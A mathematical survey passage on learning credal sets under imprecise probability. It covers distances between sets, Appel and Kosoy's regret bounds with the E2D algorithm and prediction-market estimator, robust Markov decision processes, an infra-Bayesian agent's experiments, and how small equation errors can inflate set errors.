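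Chau and colleagues state that the Choquet integral equals the lower expectation if the lower probability is *2-monotone*, meaning that for any events A and B,

ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B)

But this also requires the credal set to contain every distribution that satisfies the event bounds. Although the lower probability in the example is 2-monotone, the equality fails for the segment. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) avoids the problem by defining the credal set as all distributions that satisfy the bounds.

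Under both conditions, the metrics equal the largest difference in guarantees over the chosen class. For total variation, the Hausdorff distance also equals the largest difference in event bounds. This is because, if f takes values in [0, 1], the difference between its two Choquet integrals is an average of differences in event bounds, so it can't exceed the largest of these.

Sets defined by upper and lower limits on each outcome's probability satisfy both conditions. So does *ε-contamination*, in which a known distribution P produces the outcome with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary distribution produces it otherwise. The lower expectation of f is (1 − ε) E_P[f] + ε min f. If the agent has P wrong by a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the two contaminated sets are 0.08 apart, because the arbitrary part is the same in both and P has weight 0.8.

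The conditions often fail for sets built from several trained models. Chau and colleagues, in their experiments, take the lowest probability that any of ten predictors assigns to each event. As with the segment, the set of mixtures of the ten predictions is usually smaller than the set of all distributions that satisfy these lower bounds.

Chau and colleagues state that if the class of functions comes arbitrarily close to every bounded continuous function, then convergence in their distance is equivalent to convergence of the Choquet integral of every bounded continuous function. They prove that convergence in the distance implies convergence of the integrals, but the converse is false. Such a class contains functions whose values at 0 and 1/n differ by arbitrarily large amounts, so the point mass at 1/n is infinitely far from the point mass at 0 for every n, even though the integral of every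 bounded continuous function converges. On a compact outcome space, limiting both the size and the steepness of the functions, as in the KR distance, solves this.

### Measures of a set's uncertainty

Chau and colleagues also use their distance to measure how imprecise a single model is, by comparing each event's lowest probability with its highest. González-García and colleagues object that different credal sets can share these bounds, and they define measures directly on the set. With total variation, their three measures for a classifier's credal set are

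- total uncertainty, which is 1 minus the largest of the labels' lowest probabilities,
- aleatoric uncertainty (the randomness that would remain if the right distribution were known), which is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest label and so gives a range of values over the set, and
- epistemic uncertainty, which is the measure described earlier, half the set's maximal distance from itself.

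For both the segment and the parallelogram, total uncertainty is 0.7 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. Only the aleatoric range differs, running from 0.5 to 0.65 on the segment and from 0.5 to 0.667 on the parallelogram, which contains the uniform distribution. So the epistemic measure doesn't avoid the objection when it uses total variation. González-García and colleagues prove that, with total variation, this measure is exactly half the one based on event bounds.

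Other classes of functions can separate such sets. The paper suggests Lipschitz functions for labels with a natural order, so that confusing neighbouring labels counts for less. But a set's epistemic uncertainty doesn't depend on where the set is, so it can't show whether a learned set is close to the true one. The intervals [0.3, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.9] have the same epistemic uncertainty, although an action with utility 1 on success and 0 on failure guarantees an expected utility of 0.3 over the first and 0.6 over the second.

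### Protecting more utilities makes learning slower

Each of these Hausdorff distances is the largest error in any guarantee over some class of utilities. Enlarging the class covers more utilities but cannot reduce the distance between a learned set and the true one, so a learner needs at least as much data to make that distance small. Total variation covers every bounded utility, but the empirical distribution may never get closer than 1 to the true distribution. KR distance excludes utilities that jump, and the error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

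*Statistical optimal transport* explains the slow rates in a similar way. A statistical test based on the Wasserstein-1 distance checks for every kind of difference between two distributions, so it has little power to detect any particular kind. A test that compares only the means misses most differences but detects a shift in the mean very accurately.

Smaller classes of utilities allow faster learning in high dimensions. In *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025), the distance gives less weight to fine detail, and the error from n samples is at most a constant divided by √n, where only the constant depends on the dimension. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies a distance that projects both distributions onto a line, measures the Wasserstein distance between the projections, and averages over all directions.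 Its rates don't depend on the dimension either. The Wasserstein-1 version protects utilities that are averages, over all directions, of 1-Lipschitz functions of the projected outcome. A utility that depends sharply on a combination of many coordinates may get little protection.

If the agent knows in advance which utilities it will need, they don't have to be smooth. Suppose it lists 1,000 utilities with values in [0, 1] and draws 10,000 independent samples from P. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to differ from its expected value, there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 sample averages are within 0.023 of their expected values. This guarantee holds in any dimension, even if every utility has jumps. But it doesn't cover a utility that the agent chooses after seeing the samples, such as the one that is 1 on the sampled outcomes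 and 0 everywhere else.

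## Can a learner get close to the true set?

When an agent draws independent samples from one fixed distribution, its estimate approaches that distribution in KR distance. A credal set is harder to learn. Nature may pick a different member in every round and never pick some members, so the data may never reveal the whole set.

Suppose the success probability of the first action in the running example can be anything in [0.3, 0.6], but nature uses 0.5 in each of the first million rounds. The agent would see the same data if the true set were {0.5} or [0.45, 0.9]. If the agent concludes that the probability is always 0.5, its set is at a Hausdorff distance of 0.2 from the true one, because nature may still switch to 0.3 at any time. More rounds at 0.5 won't reduce that distance.

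Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis true if nature always picks from the credal set that the hypothesis assigns to the agent's action. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If nature always uses 0.5, then [0.3, 0.6], [0.45, 0.9] and the single value 0.5 are all true, and the agent's experience could give it no reason to single out one of them as the real constraint.

Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that every credal set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains on samples from that distribution. These assumptions suit a robot that practises in an accurate simulator before it works in the real world, but not an agent that has to learn from the world itself, where nature chooses which distributions in the set generate the agent's data.

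Kosoy and Pathak point out that the agent may not need the missing information. In their setting, the true hypothesis corresponds to a linear subspace that contains every average outcome nature may produce. If nature only uses a smaller subspace, no data can distinguish the two subspaces. But the agent loses nothing by ignoring directions that nature never uses, because they never affect its reward.

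### Regret against a hypothesis

Appel and Kosoy therefore ask whether a learner can earn what a true hypothesis guarantees, even if it never finds the whole set. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action and sees an outcome, which determines a reward between 0 and 1. Let g_M(a) be the guarantee of action a under the hypothesis M, and let V_M be the highest of these guarantees, the maximin value. The agent's *regret* against M is

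T × V_M − expected total reward

in whichever environment is worst for the agent among those that make M true. Nature's choices in that environment may depend on everything that has happened so far.

In the running example, the maximin value is the certain payment of 0.32. An agent that always takes the payment has no regret against this hypothesis, even if the risky action would have succeeded 60% of the time. Suppose the agent also considers a second hypothesis, under which the risky action succeeds with a probability of at least 0.5. If the actual probability is always 0.55, both hypotheses are true, and low regret against the second requires an average reward of nearly 0.5. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class therefore earns nearly the highest reward that any true hypothesis in the class guarantees. It can take advantage of a favourable environment as long as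 some hypothesis in the class describes what makes it favourable.

### The direction of error that data can reveal

Appel and Kosoy measure a learner's error by the one-sided Hellinger distance from its estimate to a true hypothesis. They use a one-sided distance because outcomes will keep being inconsistent with an estimate that lies outside the true set, but may never show that the true set extends beyond the estimate.

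This is the opposite of the direction that makes a static promise safe. The estimate 0.5 is at distance zero from [0.3, 0.6], but an agent that relies on it overstates the risky action's guarantee by 0.2. If the estimate lies inside M's credal sets, the best action under M has an estimated value of at least V_M, but this does not ensure that the agent will receive the reward it expects.

In an example from Appel and Kosoy, a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from a certain action, the environment gives 0.8, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The one-sided distance is zero because 0.9 is consistent with "at least 0.7", but the estimate is too high by 0.1 in every round. This error does harm if there is a second action for which the same hypothesis guarantees 0.85 and the agent estimates the reward correctly. The agent prefers the first action because 0.9 is more than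 0.85, but it receives only 0.8. Its regret grows by 0.05 per round, or 50 over 1,000 rounds, while the one-sided distance stays at zero.

They therefore require two separate bounds from any method of estimation. Let Q_t be the estimate in round t, and let δ be a small probability of failure (not a distance, as it was earlier). The *inaccuracy bound* β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to any true hypothesis M:

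Σ D²(Q_t → M) ≤ β

The *optimism bound* α limits the total overestimate of reward:

Σ (estimated reward − expected reward from nature's actual choice) ≤ α

Both sums run over all T rounds and average over the agent's random choice of action. Each bound must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the first sum is zero, but the second is 100 after 1,000 rounds, so a method with a small α would have to lower its estimate towards 0.8. The agent would then switch to the second action.

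If each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the second bound is unnecessary. Nature has only one choice under the true hypothesis, so an estimate close to that hypothesis is also close to nature's choice. A credal set can contain distributions that are far apart, so an estimate can lie in the true set and still be far from the distribution nature chooses.

The optimism bound compares the estimate with what nature does, not with the worst it could do. Kosoy stresses this in a discussion under *Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the forum post that announced the work. The bound can replace the missing direction of error when the goal is to earn reward over many rounds, but the estimate for the next round is still not a guarantee.

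### Choosing actions that either pay or inform

An agent with accurate estimates can still do badly if it never tries an action that would expose a mistake. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty by the *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient*, which they adapt from a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues for hypotheses with single distributions. For an estimate Q, it is

dec_ε(Q) = min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) × (V_M − R_Q(p))

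subject to Σ w(M) × D²_p(Q → M) ≤ ε²

Here p is the agent's distribution over actions, and R_Q(p) is the expected reward of p under the agent's estimate Q. D²_p(Q → M) is the squared one-sided distance from Q to M, averaged over actions drawn from p. The weights w(M) are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. The coefficient dec_ε of a class of hypotheses is the largest value of dec_ε(Q) over all estimates Q.

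An opponent looks for hypotheses whose guaranteed reward is much higher than the agent expects to earn, but which the agent could hardly distinguish from its estimate through its actions. The agent chooses p to make the worst such shortfall small. Such a hypothesis is dangerous because it may be true while nature behaves almost exactly as the estimate predicts. The distance is one-sided because this only requires the hypothesis to contain something close to the estimate.

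Suppose the agent estimates a success probability of 0.5 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2. The first hypothesis matches these estimates exactly. The second sets no limits on action 1 but guarantees a success probability of at least 0.9 for action 2. If the agent takes only action 1, it can never rule out the second hypothesis, and the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it takes action 2 with probability q, it expects to lose 0.1q, but the average squared distance to the second hypothesis rises to 0.155q. For ε = 0.01, the best q is about 0.05, and exploring at this rate lowers the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.01.

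The coefficient is "fuzzy" because it has no sharp cutoff. If a hypothesis's squared distance from the estimate is 2ε², the opponent can give it a weight of one half, so half its shortfall counts. A related coefficient from the older theory ignores all hypotheses beyond its cutoff. When Appel and Kosoy tried to extend the corresponding algorithm to credal sets, they could not prove a regret bound for those hypotheses.

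Their algorithm, *Estimations to Decisions* or E2D, sets ε² = β/T and repeats these steps in every round:

1. Obtain an estimate from the estimation method.
2. Find the distribution p that attains the minimum in dec_ε(Q), considering only the hypotheses that remain.
3. Draw an action from p, take it, and observe the outcome.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the estimates so far exceeds β.

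The regret against every hypothesis in the class is then at most

2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ

To prove this, Appel and Kosoy split each round's regret into two parts: the maximin value minus the estimated reward, and the estimated reward minus the reward nature gives on average. Over all rounds, the second part adds up to at most α. To bound the first part, let e be the squared distance from the round's estimate to the true hypothesis. If e is at most ε², the opponent could have given the true hypothesis a weight of 1, so the first part is at most dec_ε. If e is larger, the opponent could still have given it a weight of ε²/e, so the first part is at most (e/ε²) × dec_ε. In either case, it is at most (1 + e/ε²) × dec_ε. The values of e add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the first part adds up to at most 2T × dec_ε. The term 2Tδ covers the chance that the bound α or β fails, since the regret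 can't exceed T.

### Estimating with a prediction market

E2D needs an estimation method for which both α and β are small. Averaging past outcomes can give an optimism bound that grows in proportion to T, so Appel and Kosoy instead run an imaginary prediction market called the Robust Universal Estimator. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the bettors' wealth adds up to 1. A pessimistic bettor wagers that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Another bettor, with very little wealth, always bets on the uniform distribution, which prevents division by zero.

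For each action, the market's prediction is the single distribution Q that minimises

Σ wealth(M) × 2D²(Q → M) + wealth of the pessimist × λ × E_Q[reward]

where λ is about √(ln 2 / T) and the uniform bettor counts as one more hypothesis. The prediction is therefore a compromise between the hypotheses, weighted by wealth, and the pessimist pulls it slightly towards lower rewards.

When an outcome o occurs, the wealth of a hypothesis's bettor is multiplied by

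√(P(o)/Q(o)) + D²(Q → M)

where P is the member of the hypothesis's credal set nearest to Q. If Q is already in the set, P equals Q and the multiplier is 1, so this bettor neither wins nor loses. The pessimist's multiplier is 1 + λ × (predicted reward − actual reward). The multipliers, weighted by wealth, average exactly 1 for every possible outcome. This follows from the choice of Q as a minimum, since moving a little probability towards any outcome leaves the minimised sum unchanged to first order. Total wealth therefore stays at 1, and no bettor can keep making a profit.

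If the hypothesis is [0.3, 0.6] and the market predicts success with probability 0.8, the member of the hypothesis nearest to the market's prediction is 0.6. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.89 after a success and by 1.44 after a failure. The logarithm of the bettor's wealth rises by an average of 0.076 per round if the true probability is 0.6, and by 0.22 if it is 0.3. The bettor gains more when the true probability is 0.3, even though it bets as if the probability were 0.6.

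Convexity makes this work for every choice nature can make. Since P is the nearest member to Q, moving from P towards any other member can't reduce the distance to Q. Appel and Kosoy use this to show that the bettor does at least as well, by the measure their proof uses, when nature picks another member as when it picks P. Their proof doesn't depend on which members nature picks or whether its choices settle down.

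The inaccuracy bound follows from the limit on wealth. With n hypotheses, each bettor starts with 1/(2n), so its wealth can grow at most by a factor of 2n. The bettor for a true hypothesis gains whenever the prediction is outside its credal set, so this can't happen often. After an allowance for luck,

β = ln(2n/δ)

Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of hypotheses at most doubles β. This is close to the bound for ordinary Bayesian updating.

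For the optimism bound, the pessimist starts with about half the total wealth, so it can at most double its money. It gains about λ times the market's overestimate in each round and loses at most λ² to the curvature of the logarithm. The total overestimate is therefore at most ln 2/λ + Tλ, which equals 2√(T ln 2) for the chosen λ. Adding an allowance for luck gives

α = √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

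In the example with rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against a prediction of 0.9, but the pessimist profits until the prediction falls.

For example, if there are 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 1/T, and dec_ε = ε, these bounds limit the regret to about 1,420 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.14 per round. After a million rounds, the regret is at most 0.016 per round.

The market's prediction for each action is a single distribution, so the learner ends up with a point that is usually in or near the true set, not an estimate of the set itself. The Hausdorff distance can therefore stay as large as the set is wide. Suppose nature uses 0.5 for half a million rounds and then 0.3 for another half a million, and the agent keeps taking the risky action. Right after the switch, the prediction may be 0.2 too high. With δ = 0.01, α is about 4,700, so if the earlier overestimates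 and underestimates cancelled out, the prediction can stay 0.2 too high for at most about 23,500 rounds. This is a small part of the million rounds, but the error would be serious for someone who relied on the prediction during that time.

The market resembles Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In both, the prices prevent any trader from making unlimited profits. Kosoy concludes that if any of the hypotheses is true, the predictions converge into its credal set.

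### Infinitely many hypotheses

The bound ln(2n/δ) is useless if n is infinite, and even one unknown endpoint of an interval gives infinitely many hypotheses. A standard remedy is to choose a finite *cover*, a list of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within ε of one on the list. Appel and Kosoy measure this with the Hausdorff distance based on Hellinger distance, and the distance must be at most ε for every action. (This ε can be chosen separately from the one in E2D.)

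But running the market on the cover alone could fail, because the true hypothesis may not be on the list and the listed hypotheses near it may be false. Suppose the true interval is [0.3, 0.6] and the nearest one on the list is [0.35, 0.65]. In Hellinger distance, the lower ends are 0.038 apart and the upper ends 0.037, so the listed interval is close enough for a cover with ε = 0.04. But if nature uses 0.3, it violates the listed hypothesis. The proof that the bettor for a true hypothesis profits then doesn't apply to the bettor for the listed one, and small violations can add up over many rounds.

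The solution is to enlarge each listed set by adding every distribution within ε of it. With ε = 0.04, [0.35, 0.65] grows to about [0.297, 0.703], which contains the true interval. Nature always picks from the true set, and therefore from the enlarged one, so the enlarged hypothesis is true. The market's inaccuracy bound then applies in full to the enlarged hypothesis, with the size of the cover in place of n.

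This bound limits the distance from the prediction to the enlarged set, but E2D needs the distance to the true set. By the triangle inequality, every member of the enlarged set is within 2ε of the true set, since it is within ε of the listed set, and every member of the listed set is within ε of the true one. Squaring a sum of two distances gives at most twice the sum of their squares, so the squared distance from the prediction to the true set is at most

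2 × (squared distance to the enlarged set) + 2 × (2ε)²

The second term is 8ε² per round. For a cover with N hypotheses, this gives

β = 2 ln(2N/δ) + 8Tε²

The argument uses both directions of the Hausdorff distance. The distance from the true set to the listed set must be small for the enlarged set to contain the true set, and the distance from the listed set to the true set must be small for the enlarged set not to extend far beyond it.

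Over 10,000 rounds, ε = 0.04 adds 128 to β, while ε = 0.01 adds only 8 but needs a longer list of hypotheses. If the list's length N grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the dimension of the class, then choosing ε = 1/√T keeps the second term of β at 8 and makes the first term grow like d × ln T. Appel and Kosoy thus get the same dependence on dimension and time as in the theory for single distributions. The optimism bound doesn't change, because the pessimist's bets don't depend on the number of hypotheses.

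A hypothesis that must be a single distribution for each action can't be widened in this way to include its neighbours. With credal sets, a slightly wrong hypothesis can be replaced by one that is vaguer but true. The extra vagueness doesn't itself help the market, but the market needs a true hypothesis to bet on.

### How good are these bounds?

If dec_ε shrinks like ε^p and the estimation errors are small, the regret of E2D grows like T^(1 − p/2), apart from logarithms. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound that no learner can beat. Suppose that dec_ε shrinks more slowly than ε^p for some p between 0 and 1. Then the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to

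T × dec_ε, with ε = (T ln T)^(−1/(2(1 − p)))

The proof starts with the estimate Q that makes the coefficient largest. For each hypothesis near Q, nature uses the member of that hypothesis's credal set closest to Q. The agent then sees nearly the same data under all these hypotheses and can't adapt its actions to the right one, so it suffers the shortfall that the coefficient measures. The proof must subtract an error of roughly ε√(T ln T) for the small differences in the data. This forces ε to be very small, which weakens the bound.

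| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | Does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The table ignores logarithms and the overhead of estimation. The gap in the second row is large, since over a million rounds T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(1/2) is 1,000. For single distributions, the known lower bounds are much tighter.

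Even so, the two bounds determine which classes a learner can learn with regret that grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1. E2D achieves this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and there is a method whose estimation errors grow no faster than T^p for some p below 1. No learner can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

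These results do not bound the computing time. The market and E2D both solve optimisation problems over all actions and hypotheses in every round. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for one linear special case, and they leave efficient learning in the general setting as an open problem.

### Learning in robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a *robust* Markov decision process, they determine only a credal set, and the actual distribution can be any member of that set and can change at every step. Appel and Kosoy study a version with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. They treat each episode as one round of their general setting, so an "action" is a policy for the episode and an "outcome" is everything that happens in it.

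They prove that some learner has a regret of order

H × √(S³AT)

after T episodes, apart from logarithms. This requires some permitted behaviour of nature under which the expected reward still to come never exceeds 1. The earlier bound, by Yi Tian and colleagues in 2021, was of order H² × (SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). One factor of H in it comes from allowing larger rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, this takes 40 million episodes.

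The class of all robust Markov decision processes has infinite dimension, so the covering argument doesn't work on it directly. Appel and Kosoy replace each process by a much simpler surrogate. For each step and state, the surrogate has one recommended action and one inequality,

E[reward + f(next state)] ≥ c

and it allows nature to do anything after any other action. One can take f to be the guaranteed reward from the next state onwards and c to be the guaranteed reward from the current state, both under the best policy. Every distribution that the original process allows after the recommended action then satisfies the inequality, so the surrogate is true whenever the original is. It also has the same maximin value, so low regret against the surrogate means low regret against the original.

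The surrogate needs only S + 1 numbers per state and step, instead of a whole convex set. The agent thus learns the part of the true set that supports the guarantee and leaves most of the set unlearned. Appel and Kosoy build a special market for these surrogates and replace the one-sided Hellinger distance with a different measure of error.

The learner is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to √T. Research on games has since lowered the regret. A robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a two-player game in which the opponent picks distributions from the credal sets and the agent doesn't observe those choices. Tian and colleagues showed that regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the episode length H, so this comparison gives no useful guarantee for long episodes. Comparing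 the agent with the maximin value avoids the problem.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a stricter standard than the maximin value, which becomes the best-policy standard when the opponent never changes its policy. The regret grew like √T when the opponent's behaviour varied only moderately, but like T^(2/3) in the worst case. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) then achieved a regret of order H^(3/2) × S × √(AT) against every opponent under the stricter standard. Their bound grows with S rather than S^(3/2). Their algorithm keeps a collection of candidate predictions of future losses, each with its own policy, so it too achieves the guarantee without first identifying everything the opponent could do.

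### The first implemented agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, which doesn't use E2D or the prediction market. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite set of a-measures and keeps only the extreme ones that can determine a minimum. It can combine hypotheses in a classical mixture, which gives them probabilities, or in a "Knightian" mixture, which takes their union and uses the worst case. In every round, the agent computes the worst-case expected reward of each policy on a finite list, follows the best policy, and updates its a-measures on the outcome.

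In the first test, the agent had a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. The two agents behaved identically, as they should, in four problems with two actions each.

The second test had two actions, with success probabilities anywhere in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8] respectively. The infra-Bayesian agent had the correct intervals from the start and learned nothing. It always took the second action, which guarantees 0.4. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one combination of interval endpoints, so some chose the first action, which guarantees only 0.3. Compared with the better action in the actual environment, the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per round, while a Bayesian agent that chooses the first action can lose 0.5. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second action, as the paper acknowledges.

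A third test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will not take an open box containing $1. The agent left the dollar when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and took both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so here too it had nothing to learn.

Only the last test involved learning with a credal set. One of two actions succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the action that succeeds more often also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which action succeeds more often and a Knightian mixture for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability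 to the world being risky. Greedy agents always took the action with the highest expected reward, while the others used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
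| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the actual world, a harder standard than the maximin value. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than either Bayesian with the wrong one. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore comes from not needing a prior for the risk.

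In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6. The better action is worth 0.4 more per round, so this regret equals that of taking the worse action 99 times. Once the agent learns which action succeeds more often, it avoids that action because it might be the dangerous one, so it gathers little evidence that the world is safe. Its worst case therefore remains a risky world, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

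E2D would treat "the world is safe" as a hypothesis with a higher maximin value and explore enough to keep its long-run regret against that hypothesis low. In this problem, that exploration could lose 1,000 all at once. The regret bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, so they would have to grow with the size of the possible loss.

The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes, small hypothesis classes and "stateless" problems, in which an action affects the current reward but not the situation the agent faces next. Its designers supplied the credal sets in every test, so the experiments don't measure how an agent performs when its sets are slightly wrong.

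## When does a small error in describing a set become a large error in the set?

A learner usually estimates numbers, such as the coefficients of an equation, and its credal set contains every distribution that satisfies the equation. A small error in the numbers can cause a much larger error in the set.

Suppose there are three outcomes with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, and the agent knows only that

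p2 = s (p1 − 0.5)

with s = 0.02. Since p2 can't be negative, p1 is at least 0.5. The credal set is the line segment from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to about (0.990, 0.010, 0), so an action that is worth 1 if outcome 1 occurs and 0 otherwise guarantees 0.5. Now add 0.002 to the right side. The equation becomes p2 = 0.02 (p1 − 0.4), which allows p1 to be as low as 0.4. The guarantee falls by 0.1, which is 50 times the change in the equation.

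The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and the equation describes a line through it. The line crosses the edge where p2 = 0 at p1 = 0.5. Because the line is almost parallel to that edge, shifting it slightly moves the crossing point a long way.

Locating the crossing point can therefore take a lot of data. If the agent knows that s is 0.02 and wants to find the crossing point to within about 0.01, it has to estimate p2 − 0.02 p1 to within 0.0002. If nature keeps p1 at 0.9, outcome 2 occurs in 0.8% of rounds, and a standard error of 0.0002 takes about 200,000 rounds. The agent can estimate the current value of p1 with a standard error of 0.01 in only 900 rounds, but that doesn't show how low nature can make p1.

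The set is discontinuous at s = 0, where the equation becomes p2 = 0 and allows any p1 from 0 to 1, so the action guarantees nothing. For every positive s, however small, the action guarantees 0.5. An agent that estimates s = 0.0001 when the true value is 0 will therefore overstate the guarantee by 0.5. If it instead estimates 0 when the true value is 0.0001, it will understate the guarantee by 0.5 and may reject a good action, but it will get at least what it calculated.

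This asymmetry is general. If the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones, any limit of distributions that satisfy the estimated equations also satisfies the true equations, so with finitely many outcomes the one-sided distance from the learned set to the true set tends to 0. The one-sided distance from the true set to the learned set may not tend to 0, and the worst-case guarantee for a fixed action depends on that distance.

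An agent can protect itself by requiring the equation to hold only approximately. If it estimates s = 0.0001 and knows the true value is between 0 and 0.0002, it can accept every distribution for which the two sides differ by at most 0.00005. This wider set contains the true set, but even this small tolerance allows p1 = 0, so the calculated guarantee drops to 0.

### The sine of a subspace

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, measures this sensitivity with a ratio called the *sine*. Let D be the set of possible average outcomes, which in the example is the triangle. Let B be the affine subspace of all solutions to the equations, including solutions with negative "probabilities". The part of B inside D is the credal set. The sine of B relative to D is the smallest value, or the limit of the smallest values, of

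(distance from p to D) / (distance from p to the part of B inside D)

over all points p that are in B but not in D. A small sine means that a point can satisfy the equations exactly and be almost a probability distribution, yet be far from every distribution that satisfies them.

In the example, the point (0.4, −0.002, 0.602) solves the original equation. If distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, as for total variation, this point is 0.002 from the triangle but 0.102 from the credal set. The ratio is 0.0196, and no other point on the line gives a smaller one. For any positive s, the sine is s/(1 + s). (Kosoy's distance is twice as large, but the ratio is the same.)

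The sine limits how much an error can grow. Let y be a distribution at distance e from B, and let p be the point of B nearest to y. Since y is in D, p is within e of D, and so within e/sine of the credal set. By the triangle inequality,

distance from y to the credal set ≤ (1/sine + 1) × e

For s = 0.02, the factor is 52. The distribution (0.4, 0, 0.6) is 0.00196 from the line, so it is at most 0.102 from the credal set. The actual distance is 0.1. When y is in the true set and B comes from the learned equation, the inequality bounds the error in the direction that can break a guarantee. The agent can calculate the factor from its own equation, without knowing the true one. At s = 0.0001 the factor is about 10,000, so the agent should not rely on the guarantee it calculates.

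Appel and Kosoy describe the sine as measuring the angle between the set and the walls of the probability simplex. When the simplex is a triangle and the set is a line across it, a small angle between the line and an edge can turn a small error in the equation into a large error in the set only if the line leaves the triangle through that edge. The table gives the Hausdorff distance, in total variation, that results from a small error in each of four equations.

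| Equation | Error | Sine | Change in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2 = 0.01 | 0.01 becomes 0.012 | 1 | 0.002 |
| p2 = 0.02 (p1 + p2) | 0.02 becomes 0.022 | 1 | 0.002 |
| p2 = 0.2 (p1 − 0.5) | 0.002 added to the right side | 0.167 | 0.01 |
| p2 = 0.02 (p1 − 0.5) | 0.002 added to the right side | 0.0196 | 0.1 |

The equation in the second row gives outcome 2 a conditional probability of 0.02 when outcome 3 doesn't occur. Its line makes about the same angle with the edge as the line in the last row, but it passes through the corner where outcome 3 is certain, so changing the slope doesn't move that end of the segment.

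Kosoy proves that fixing a single conditional probability always gives a sine of 1. Fixing the probabilities of k events gives a sine of at least 1/k, whatever those probabilities are, as long as every combination of the events is possible. In other cases, an easy bound to check, also from Kosoy, is that the sine is at least m if the credal set contains a distribution that gives every outcome a probability of at least m. In the example with s = 0.02, the distribution with the largest minimum probability is about (0.981, 0.0096, 0.0096), so the bound is 0.0096, roughly half the actual sine.

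To see why this bound holds, suppose that p is outside the triangle and its negative coordinates add up to −v. Its distance from the triangle is then v. A mixture that gives weight v/(v + m) to the well-spread distribution and the rest to p has no negative coordinates. This mixture is in the credal set, and its distance from p is at most v/m, so the ratio is at least m.

### Why the smallest sine in a class can be zero

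Kosoy's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows that if D is a polytope, the sine of any single subspace that meets D is positive. A polytope has finitely many faces, each corresponding to a linear inequality. A point in B outside the credal set violates at least one of these inequalities by an amount at least proportional to its distance from the credal set.

Curved outcome sets don't have this property. If D is a ball of radius 1 and B is a tangent line, a point on B at a small distance t from the point of contact is only about t²/2 from D. The ratio of these distances is about t/2, which approaches 0 as t shrinks, so the sine is 0. If B instead passes through the ball at distance r from its centre, Kosoy's lower bound on the sine is √(1 − r²), which is 0.045 for r = 0.999.

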